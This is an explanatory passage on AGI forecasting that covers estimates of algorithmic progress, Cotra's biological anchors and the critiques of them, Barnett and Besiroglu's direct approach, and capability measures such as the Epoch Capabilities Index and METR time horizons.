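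The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency appears to grow 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as the Transformer.

This work's weakness is how far it extrapolates. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figures for 2023 lie about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. An error of 0.05 in the exponent that describes how the saving grows would change the result by a factor of about 1.8. The measurements show convincingly that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale in small models, but the 352x figure is much less certain.

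### New ideas, better data and double counting

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which he revised in February 2026. He argues that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have probably saved less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. He assigns the rest of the progress to other causes:

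- methods that let models handle much longer passages of text
- engineering that gets more out of the hardware, which has a ceiling because no chip can run at more than 100% of its peak speed
- better training data, including text written by experts and by other models
- new kinds of training, such as learning from human ratings, whose benefit isn't really a saving in compute

Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a recent open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, engineering 2.5x and better data 8x. He chose these factors to multiply to 600, so the example shows only that his account is possible, and other divisions would fit equally well. Byrnes says he has no experience training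 language models.

Byrnes's warning about double counting applies to any forecast that multiplies hardware gains by algorithmic gains. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of peak speed. It buys more chips, utilisation drops to 40% because the larger number is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60%. The company might reasonably record a 1.5x improvement in its software. An outsider who has already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation would count the same gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains why Dario Amodei estimated algorithmic progress at about 4x a year, which would mean a 16,000-fold gain over seven years.

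Anson Ho accepts much of this case in his newsletter. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so efficiency gains of 10x a year would make its algorithms about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks that better data and scale-dependent gains explain much of the measured progress. But he doubts that scale explains all of it, because models improved in the preceding year without much growth in training compute. His best guess is still 10x a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x.

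Much of the difference between 30% and 10x a year arises because Byrnes's figure covers only the learning algorithm, while Ho's also covers data and post-training. The broader definition is better for forecasting AGI, since developers will use those additional gains. But it is also more likely to overstate progress, because developers choose data and training tasks to improve the abilities that benchmarks measure, and progress on other work may be slower.

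### What this does to a forecast

The table shows how much a forecast based on effective compute depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. It applies each estimate to the illustrative 12-OOM gap used earlier and holds the growth of physical compute at 4.2x a year, although that growth will probably slow.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Years to cross 12 OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the Transformer | 1.3x | 16.3 |
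| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 1.7x | 14.1 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Total gain over the LSTM | 2.1x | 12.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute for a fixed loss on text | 2.7x | 11.4 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute for a fixed ability across benchmarks | 6x | 8.6 |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10x | 7.4 |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress | 16x to 60x | 6.6 to 5.0 |

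Ho's interval for algorithmic progress runs from 2x a year, which gives 13.0 years, to 50x a year, which gives 5.2. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of physical compute, 3.6x to 4.9x a year, moves the date by only 1.3 years if algorithms improve 3x a year. If Ho's central guess is right, most of the growth in effective compute comes from algorithms, whose rate of progress is less certain than that of physical compute.

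If algorithmic gains grow with scale, slower growth in compute also means slower algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress of 63% a year against the LSTM, assuming that compute grows about 4.1x a year. If the same relationship held, the rate would fall to about 41% with compute growing 2.7x a year, and to zero if compute stopped growing.

Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports University of Chicago research which found that the improvements that help most at large scale need the most compute to discover and test. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good in small runs but not in large ones. Developers therefore have to test ideas in compute-intensive experiments, which used the largest share of OpenAI's compute in 2024. AI systems that do research might find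 better ideas with fewer experiments, but until they do, a shortage of chips or power would slow both hardware growth and algorithmic progress. A forecaster who assumes slower hardware growth after 2030 but leaves the rate of algorithmic progress unchanged will therefore probably predict AGI too early.

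## Estimates of the compute that AGI would need

To use growth in effective compute to predict when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much compute AGI would require. There is no agreed example of an AGI to measure, so this estimate has to come from indirect evidence. The best-known estimate is in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). It uses comparisons with biology, called anchors, to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 algorithms.

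### How fast a brain computes

Most of the anchors start from an estimate of how much computation the human brain does per second. Joe Carlsmith made such an estimate in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods, one of which counts the signals that cross synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each about 0.1 to 2 times a second. If imitating one signal takes between 1 and 100 FLOP, the brain performs very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely to be necessary.

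These figures describe the hardware needed to run a brain-like system. Carlsmith notes in his summary for Open Philanthropy that the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, and Cotra's model depends on that relationship.

### The six anchors

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about 1,000 times the computation of a brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
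| Short-horizon network | A network somewhat larger than a brain gets feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds of experience | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | Only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, with feedback after 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | The same network gets feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network gets feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
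| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Even the evolution anchor is too low | Not estimated | 10% |

These values come from Cotra's July 2020 draft, and later summaries differ from it. Epoch AI gives the short horizon a weight of 15% and the long horizon 20%, and Astral Codex Ten puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure.

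For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP, only about three times GPT-3's training compute. She then multiplied this by 1,000 for two reasons. AI models already needed far more experience than a person (GPT-3's training text would take a human reader about 100 lifetimes), and a brief comparison of machines with their natural counterparts suggested that machines cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make.

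She also moved probability away from amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used to train its StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and partly discounted values up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least made a lot of money trying. The adjustment removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

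That argument has grown stronger since. If algorithms became 3x more efficient each year after 2020, Grok 4's estimated training compute in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is twelve times the lifetime anchor's median, and the economy hasn't been transformed.

The evolution anchor multiplies the time since nervous systems appeared by the number of animals alive and the computation each performed. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. She thought engineers could do better than natural selection, because populations were larger than the search required and survival is a noisy test of ability. But she didn't lower the estimate, partly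 to make up for computation she hadn't counted.

Forecasters sometimes treat the evolutionary anchor as an upper bound on the compute AGI would need. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that it counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. A simulated world rich enough to reward intelligence could require far more compute than a text archive or an Atari game. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, review the criticisms and propose a different estimate based on thermodynamics.

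The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than among all possible brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so perhaps only that many parameters have to be learned through slow feedback. Cotra was sceptical. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so on this assumption, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games as quickly as people do would have cost only a few million dollars in 2020, yet nobody had managed it. Her ordinary network formula put the cost at about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had.

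### The medium-horizon anchor, worked through

The three network anchors, which carry 65% of the weight, share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second, which for reading is three or four words. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience it takes to produce one useful piece of feedback. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback that training needs. Cotra's worked example uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8.

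1. Speed: Cotra starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the brain and multiplies by ten, on the assumption that human designs are less efficient. F is 10¹⁶.
2. Size: A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input, and it would need to do this 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with a person. That allows anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra divides F by about 30, which gives P = 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in a brain.
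3. Data: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 is about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ pieces of feedback, or two per parameter.
4. Horizon: The middle of the medium range is about 32,000 seconds, or 8.8 hours. Total experience comes to 2 × 10¹⁹ seconds, which is 650 billion years.
5. Total: 10¹⁶ × 2 × 10¹⁹ = 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

Cotra's published median of 3 × 10³⁴ is about one-seventh of the product of the inputs' central values. She sampled the inputs over their full ranges, and the median of such a simulation needn't equal that product.

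The Chinchilla rule, published two years after Cotra's formula, offers a rough check on it. For a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the rule gives 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP, almost exactly Cotra's short-horizon median. Part of that agreement is luck, since her short horizon extends to 17 minutes and a token lasts a fraction of a second. Still, her formula gives a reasonable estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-sized model to predict text, though it doesn't show whether predicting text is enough for AGI.

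### What the horizon means

Cotra called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. It can range from one second to 32 years, and because the required compute is proportional to it, that range alone makes the estimate vary by nine orders of magnitude.

The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change made the model better or worse. In next-word prediction, the model gets feedback on every token. In a game, feedback might take a whole match, but it can take less. OpenAI's Dota 2 program played well with a horizon of about two minutes in matches that lasted about twenty minutes, because its skill in fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

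Cotra's argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need episodes of similar length. Shorter horizons might be enough because human raters can reward behaviour that usually leads to good results later, and developers can break long problems into short steps of reasoning. Skills learned on short problems may also transfer to longer ones.

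She also tried a simple model of training on a mixture of timescales, in which each tenfold longer timescale gets a fixed share of the remaining training data. Nobody has measured this share, but the model gives an effective horizon of 4.4 years if it is 20% and 15 minutes if it is 80%.

METR's time horizon differs from Cotra's effective horizon, which describes the feedback a model gets during training. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. A model trained entirely on next-token prediction has an effective horizon of under a second, but it may still be able to write a program that would take a person an hour.

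Astral Codex Ten concludes that Cotra's "seconds" anchor is ruled out because AI can already do tasks that take people hours. This conflates how long a task takes people with how long a model works before it gets feedback in training. If models learned those tasks mainly from short-horizon training, their success is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, because it means that short feedback generalises to long tasks. Reinforcement learning complicates this because it can delay the reward until the end of a long attempt, and outsiders don't know how much of this delayed feedback the leading models received.

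### From the requirement to a median near 2050

For each year, Cotra's model lowers the compute requirement to reflect expected algorithmic progress and estimates the largest training run that a developer could afford. The model's probability that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of the weighted distribution of requirements that lies below that run's compute.

According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years, that the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these rates increase effective compute by about 2.5x a year, slower than the 3.6x that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra and Davidson jointly.

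This table is based on the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. It starts from Cotra's figure of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020 and assumes that algorithms improve at the slow end of her range.

| Year | Requirement with that year's algorithms (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300,000 trillion |
| 2035 | 9 × 10³² | 6 × 10¹⁸ | $150 trillion |
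| 2045 | 9 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10²⁰ | $900 billion |
| 2050 | 3 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10²⁰ | $70 billion |

One percent of US GDP was about $210 billion in 2020, and economic growth would raise that limit to perhaps $350 billion by the late 2040s. The medium-horizon run therefore becomes affordable in about 2047. The other anchors shift the forecast earlier or later, depending on whether they require less or more compute. Cotra's full distribution gives a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Its median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid false precision.

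The 10% reserved for "none of these" lowers the total probability, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. She also expected the model to be too optimistic about the near future, when obstacles other than compute could cause delays, and too pessimistic about the far future, when researchers would have found other routes. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that her 2020 estimates, roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050, were close to her overall view at the time.

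### The direct approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed the "direct approach", an estimate that does not rely on biology. They asked how much compute a language model would need to produce text of a given length that a judge could not tell from a human's. They argued that a model that could do this at the length of a scientific paper could do much of the intellectual work that goes into writing one.

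A scaling law supplies the compute. In the Chinchilla formula, the loss above the floor measures how far the model's predictions are from those of an ideal predictor of human text. An ideal judge who reads a human-written passage and compares the two sets of predictions gains, on average, that many nats of evidence per token that a human wrote it. Starting from even odds, the judge needs ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, to be 90% sure:

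tokens needed ≈ 2.2 ÷ (loss − floor)

With the re-fitted constants from *Chinchilla Scaling*, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 nats per token above the floor, so an ideal judge would need about 14 tokens to tell its output from human text. For a balanced model trained with 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the judge would need 39. Human judges are much less perceptive, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a factor for how much more text a person needs.

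The compute estimate depends heavily on that factor. Under the re-fitted constants, the loss above the floor is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.178, so a passage ten times longer requires about 400,000 times as much compute. The next table applies this to a passage of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a scientific paper.

| Text a human judge needs, relative to an ideal judge | Training compute (FLOP) |
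|---|---|
| The same amount | 6 × 10³⁹ |
| 10 times as much | 1.5 × 10³⁴ |
| 100 times as much | 4 × 10²⁸ |

The range is about as wide as Cotra's, from the lifetime anchor almost to the evolution anchor, so basing the estimate on measurements of language models has not reduced the uncertainty much. The uncertainty is now about the skill of a judge rather than the brain, and researchers can at least test that skill in experiments.

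Barnett and Besiroglu read their result as an upper bound. A model that imitates human text perfectly has to reproduce every habit of style as well as the reasoning. A developer who only wants the reasoning may find a way to get it with less compute, for example with reinforcement learning. An AI can also be better than a scientist while still being easy to recognise as an AI.

The bound holds only if the scaling law continues far beyond the models it was fitted to, and if indistinguishable text is enough. Published text shows few failed attempts, so a model could imitate papers well and still be unable to produce a new finding. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model in the middle row would also need about 2 × 10¹⁷ tokens, over 700 times Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of public text. So even if the compute figure is a true upper bound, AGI could arrive after the year in which developers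 can first afford that much compute.

### Whether the brain is evidence about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's whole method. Astral Codex Ten reports that he distrusted the anchors and expected a paradigm shift that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent, much as building an aeroplane was impossible in 1900 and possible in 1920. It would then be impossible to infer from a brain's computation how much a different design needs. According to *Bio Anchors*, he reluctantly suggested that a training anchor should lie somewhere between the compute used by evolution and that used in a human childhood, with new paradigms moving AI toward childhood. On Cotra's unadjusted figures, that range is 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

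Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, concedes much of this in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He doubts that anyone will build transformative AI with the brute-force training run that Cotra describes. He expects narrower systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and become broader over time. On his reading, the anchors estimate the compute needed for a crude method that might work if nobody finds a better one, and a better one would bring transformative AI sooner.

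That reply works only if the crude method would succeed. Cotra gave an 80% probability that the long-horizon anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough. The main risk she named was that training, which adjusts parameters step by step, might never find a transformative model even among networks large enough to contain one. Astral Codex Ten observes that no paradigm change on Yudkowsky's scale had happened by 2026 and that scaling laws had mostly held. This counts against his prediction about how progress would look, but it doesn't confirm any of the anchors, because smooth progress is compatible with a requirement of either 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰ FLOP.

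### Whether the result restates Moore's law

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model adds little to the assumption that Moore's law continues, because any finite requirement becomes affordable if computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough. Astral Codex Ten replied that a forecast can rest on a background assumption and still be useful, since the model calculates when the required compute becomes affordable.

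Cotra's numbers partly support nostalgebraist. Under her assumptions, $300 billion in 2050 would buy the equivalent of about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, enough for the medium-horizon anchor. If hardware prices stayed at their 2020 level, the same money would buy the equivalent of only 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, enough for the medians of the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together carry a quarter of the weight. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 4,000 by 2050 and better algorithms for about 1,000. The date near 2050 therefore depends on hardware trends lasting thirty years, and the biological reasoning can't make that more likely.

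Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that little evidence supported the forecast of algorithmic progress, which relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on that input.

### Fixed inputs and averaged anchors

Marius Hobbhahn objects to the bio anchors model's use of fixed values for the rates of algorithmic progress and price decline. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he changed the inputs and weights and found that the most likely period for transformative AI was 2025 to 2040. He tells readers to ignore his exact weights because he used them to account for wars, pandemics and other things that the model leaves out.

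The table below shows how much the fixed rates matter by changing only how fast algorithms improve. The requirement stays at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and the budget at $300 billion, and prices follow Cotra's trend.

| Compute needed for a fixed result halves every | Year the run costs $300 billion |
|---|---|
| 3 years (slow end of Cotra's range) | 2047 |
| 2 years (fast end) | 2042 |
| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown, image recognition) | 2037 |
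| 8.4 months (Ho and colleagues, 2024, language models) | 2031 |

No developer is likely to spend $300 billion on one run by 2031, so the last date is too early. Even so, published halving times move the result by up to 16 years with the requirement held constant. Hobbhahn was right that the model should have included this uncertainty. Including it would have widened the forecast in both directions, with most of the added probability on early dates, because Cotra had already assumed slower progress than the measured rate.

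In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed an earlier draft, mainly criticises what he calls the report's ecumenical approach. Cotra's weighted mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses, one of which is roughly right, so its distribution spans all of them. A forecaster who treated each anchor as a noisy measurement of the same number would get a much narrower distribution near the middle. The mixture is safer because the anchors contradict one another about what training requires, but its weights are personal judgements. Cotra says as much, and thought that someone could reasonably give a combined probability of only about one third to the long-horizon anchor and anything requiring less compute.

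### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky's defence is that the method was never meant to find the most likely year. He compares it with climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out factors that are certain to matter, such as how hard it is to set up training for a task. He therefore uses it to judge which probabilities are defensible:

| Transformative AI by | His estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
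|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Karnofsky's case for 2060 is that developers would by then be "swimming in compute", able to afford almost any training run that the network anchors require, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He adds in *Forecasting transformative AI* that some technical reviewers thought Cotra was too conservative about horizons, and he leans toward their view.

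Bounds can be wrong for the same reasons as a point estimate. Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% for 2036 depended on Cotra's projection of slow growth in effective compute. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 the central estimates of compute-based models were in the 2030s. These models don't all forecast the same milestone, but 50% no longer looks like the highest reasonable estimate for 2036. Karnofsky's lower limits have held up better, because faster growth strengthens the case for them.

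### If the requirement is uncertain by ten orders of magnitude

Cotra's anchors, from lifetime to long horizon, span ten orders of magnitude, from 10²⁸ to 10³⁸ FLOP. Suppose that this range is all anyone knows. The table starts from Grok 4's estimated 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute in July 2025 and projects that figure forward at the two growth rates used earlier.

| Anchor | Median (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Reached at 10.7x a year | Reached at 3.6x a year |
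|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | Already passed | Already passed |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2027 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2029 | 2033 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2030 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2034 | 2041 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 2046 |

The dates in the fast column become implausible toward the bottom. Reaching the evolution anchor in 2037 would take a training run of about 10³³ physical FLOP, ten times the highest latency limit in Epoch AI's 2024 study. Spending would also have to keep growing long after it is likely to slow.

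A forecaster who can't narrow the compute requirement beyond a range of ten orders of magnitude can't support a single median year. Compute takes about 10 years to grow across that range at the fast rate and 18 at the slow one, so even perfect knowledge of future growth wouldn't fix the date to within a decade. The forecaster also can't support Cotra's ranking of the anchors or claim confidently that AGI needs much more compute than developers have now, since developers have already passed the bottom of the range.

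If effective compute keeps growing by at least 3.6x a year, it will pass all of Cotra's medians before 2050. Anyone who expects no transformative AI by then needs a reason, such as missing data, a flaw in the training method, or a compute requirement above the evolution anchor. If compute grew by only 1.5x a year, however, the same ten orders of magnitude would take 57 years.

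## From compute to measured capability

Forecasters can't test an estimate of the compute needed for AGI until somebody builds it, so they also track what existing models can do. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but loss doesn't determine benchmark scores because it is an average over all kinds of text. Two models with the same loss can differ in mathematical ability if one was trained on more mathematics. Post-training also changes what a model can do, often without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

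### Sudden jumps and scoring rules

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. If important abilities arrive like this, a smooth loss curve might give forecasters no warning of AGI.

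*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of the sudden jumps in measured ability come from the scoring rule. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two rules. One of them, exact match, gives no credit for an answer with even one error. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead scored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, the same models improved smoothly with scale.

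If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors on different tokens are independent, it gets a 20-token answer entirely right with probability p²⁰. The loss column assumes that p is also the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

| Accuracy per token | Loss per answer token (nats) | Exact success on 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 1.2% |
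| 0.90 | 0.105 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 82% |

Increasing per-token accuracy from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the exact success rate from about 1% to 36%. On a test of 100 questions, a model in the top row would almost certainly score zero and seem to lack the ability, even though its loss on the answer tokens could have been falling for years.

This explains the jump, but the jump still matters because users often care about exact success. A program with one wrong token may not run. The independence assumption is crude, because one early mistake can spoil everything after it, and a reasoning model can go back and correct itself. A forecaster can still extrapolate the smooth quantity and convert it to exact success, but that requires knowing how many steps have to go right, which nobody knows for the work an AGI would do.

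### Predicting a benchmark score

Developers predict scores in two stages. They first use small models to fit the loss on correct answers as a function of compute, then fit the score as a function of that loss. Meta did this for Llama 3.1 405B on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its prediction, extrapolated over four orders of magnitude of compute, was only slightly too low. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute, but reported that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

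Researchers who work from published scores get larger errors. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?*, David Owen (2024) extrapolated across one order of magnitude of compute, about a year and a half of growth at 4.2x a year. His average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a hard subset of BIG-bench and 18 points for individual tasks. Averages are easier to predict because the errors on separate tasks partly cancel out. That helps with forecasting general progress, but much less with forecasting when AI will be able to do a specific job.

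### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put many benchmarks on one scale, since models tend to saturate a single benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, and assumes that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

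When models are tested on the same two benchmarks, their scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. A chain of such comparisons can place GPT-4 on the same scale as a model that was never tested on any of the same benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the scale has no natural zero, so these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

A version of the index from before November 2026 covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It subtracts the score expected from random guessing, corrects for known faulty questions, keeps each model's best result on each benchmark and drops models with fewer than four scores. One of the 59 benchmarks is METR's time horizon, so agreement between the index and the time horizon is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

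The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) becomes less precise as scores on its benchmarks approach 100%. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this with a simplified model of FrontierMath's hardest tier. In that model, a score of 50% implies an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176 ± 4. The curve relating score to ability is almost flat near the top, so the same noise in the score corresponds to a much wider range of ability.

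In November 2026 Epoch AI revised the index to use a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes the new uncertainty estimates as better justified, and the revision also allows AI models to be compared directly. A Bayesian fit produces a distribution of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best value. A forecaster can use these distributions to calculate the probability that one AI model is better than another, which can't be read from overlapping error bars.

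The next table sets scores from before the revision, published by Epoch AI, against the compute estimates given earlier.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher (2021) | 5.8 × 10²³ | 104 (82 to 110) |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 111 (90 to 116) |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 126 (115 to 133) |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 128 (115 to 131) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 142 (138 to 143) |
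| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 147 (145 to 150) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 14 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B with about the same estimated compute. Grok 4 used perhaps fifteen times as much compute and scored only 6 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Compute still matters, as the gap between Gopher and Grok 4 suggests, but so do the developer's methods and the release date. It is therefore hard to predict a model's score to within ten points from its training compute alone.

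### The METR time horizon

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to interpret. METR measures it in four steps:

1. Skilled people do the tasks while METR records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts the same tasks.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter standard.

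The people timed on the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are self-contained. METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would usually need less time.

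An early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Taking 16 hours as exact, the logistic curve through those two points has a simple form, where t is the human time in hours:

success rate = 16 ÷ (16 + t)

On this curve, the model completes 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, but it is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about ten minutes. A company that needs to use the model's work without checking it would therefore care about a much shorter time horizon than the one in the headlines.

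From 2019 to 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, or 3.3x a year. Progress since 2024 has been faster, but the estimate depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026. This raised the estimated growth rate from 10x to 17x a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks of one working month (167 hours) takes 7.4 doublings, which is 4.3 years at a seven-month doubling time, 2.2 years at 109 days and 1.8 years at 89 days.

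METR's task suite now has too few long tasks to measure the best models precisely. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as "nearly saturated". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and the 95% interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about eight months of progress at 89 days per doubling, so a single result isn't enough to tell whether a model is ahead of the trend or behind it. The AI Futures Project nevertheless uses time horizons to forecast when its Automated Coder will arrive.

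### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by fitting eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to early data and checking how well each predicted the following months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, was the best choice overall for the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. A fourth index, based on unusual machine-learning problems in which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

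Forecasters could not have seen this acceleration in the trend in training compute. Compute for the largest training runs grew about 4x to 5x a year both before and after 2024, and GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The acceleration coincided with reinforcement learning and longer chains of reasoning, and the trend mostly excludes the compute used for these. Forecasters who use effective compute can count the gain as algorithmic progress afterwards, but that wouldn't have helped them predict it.

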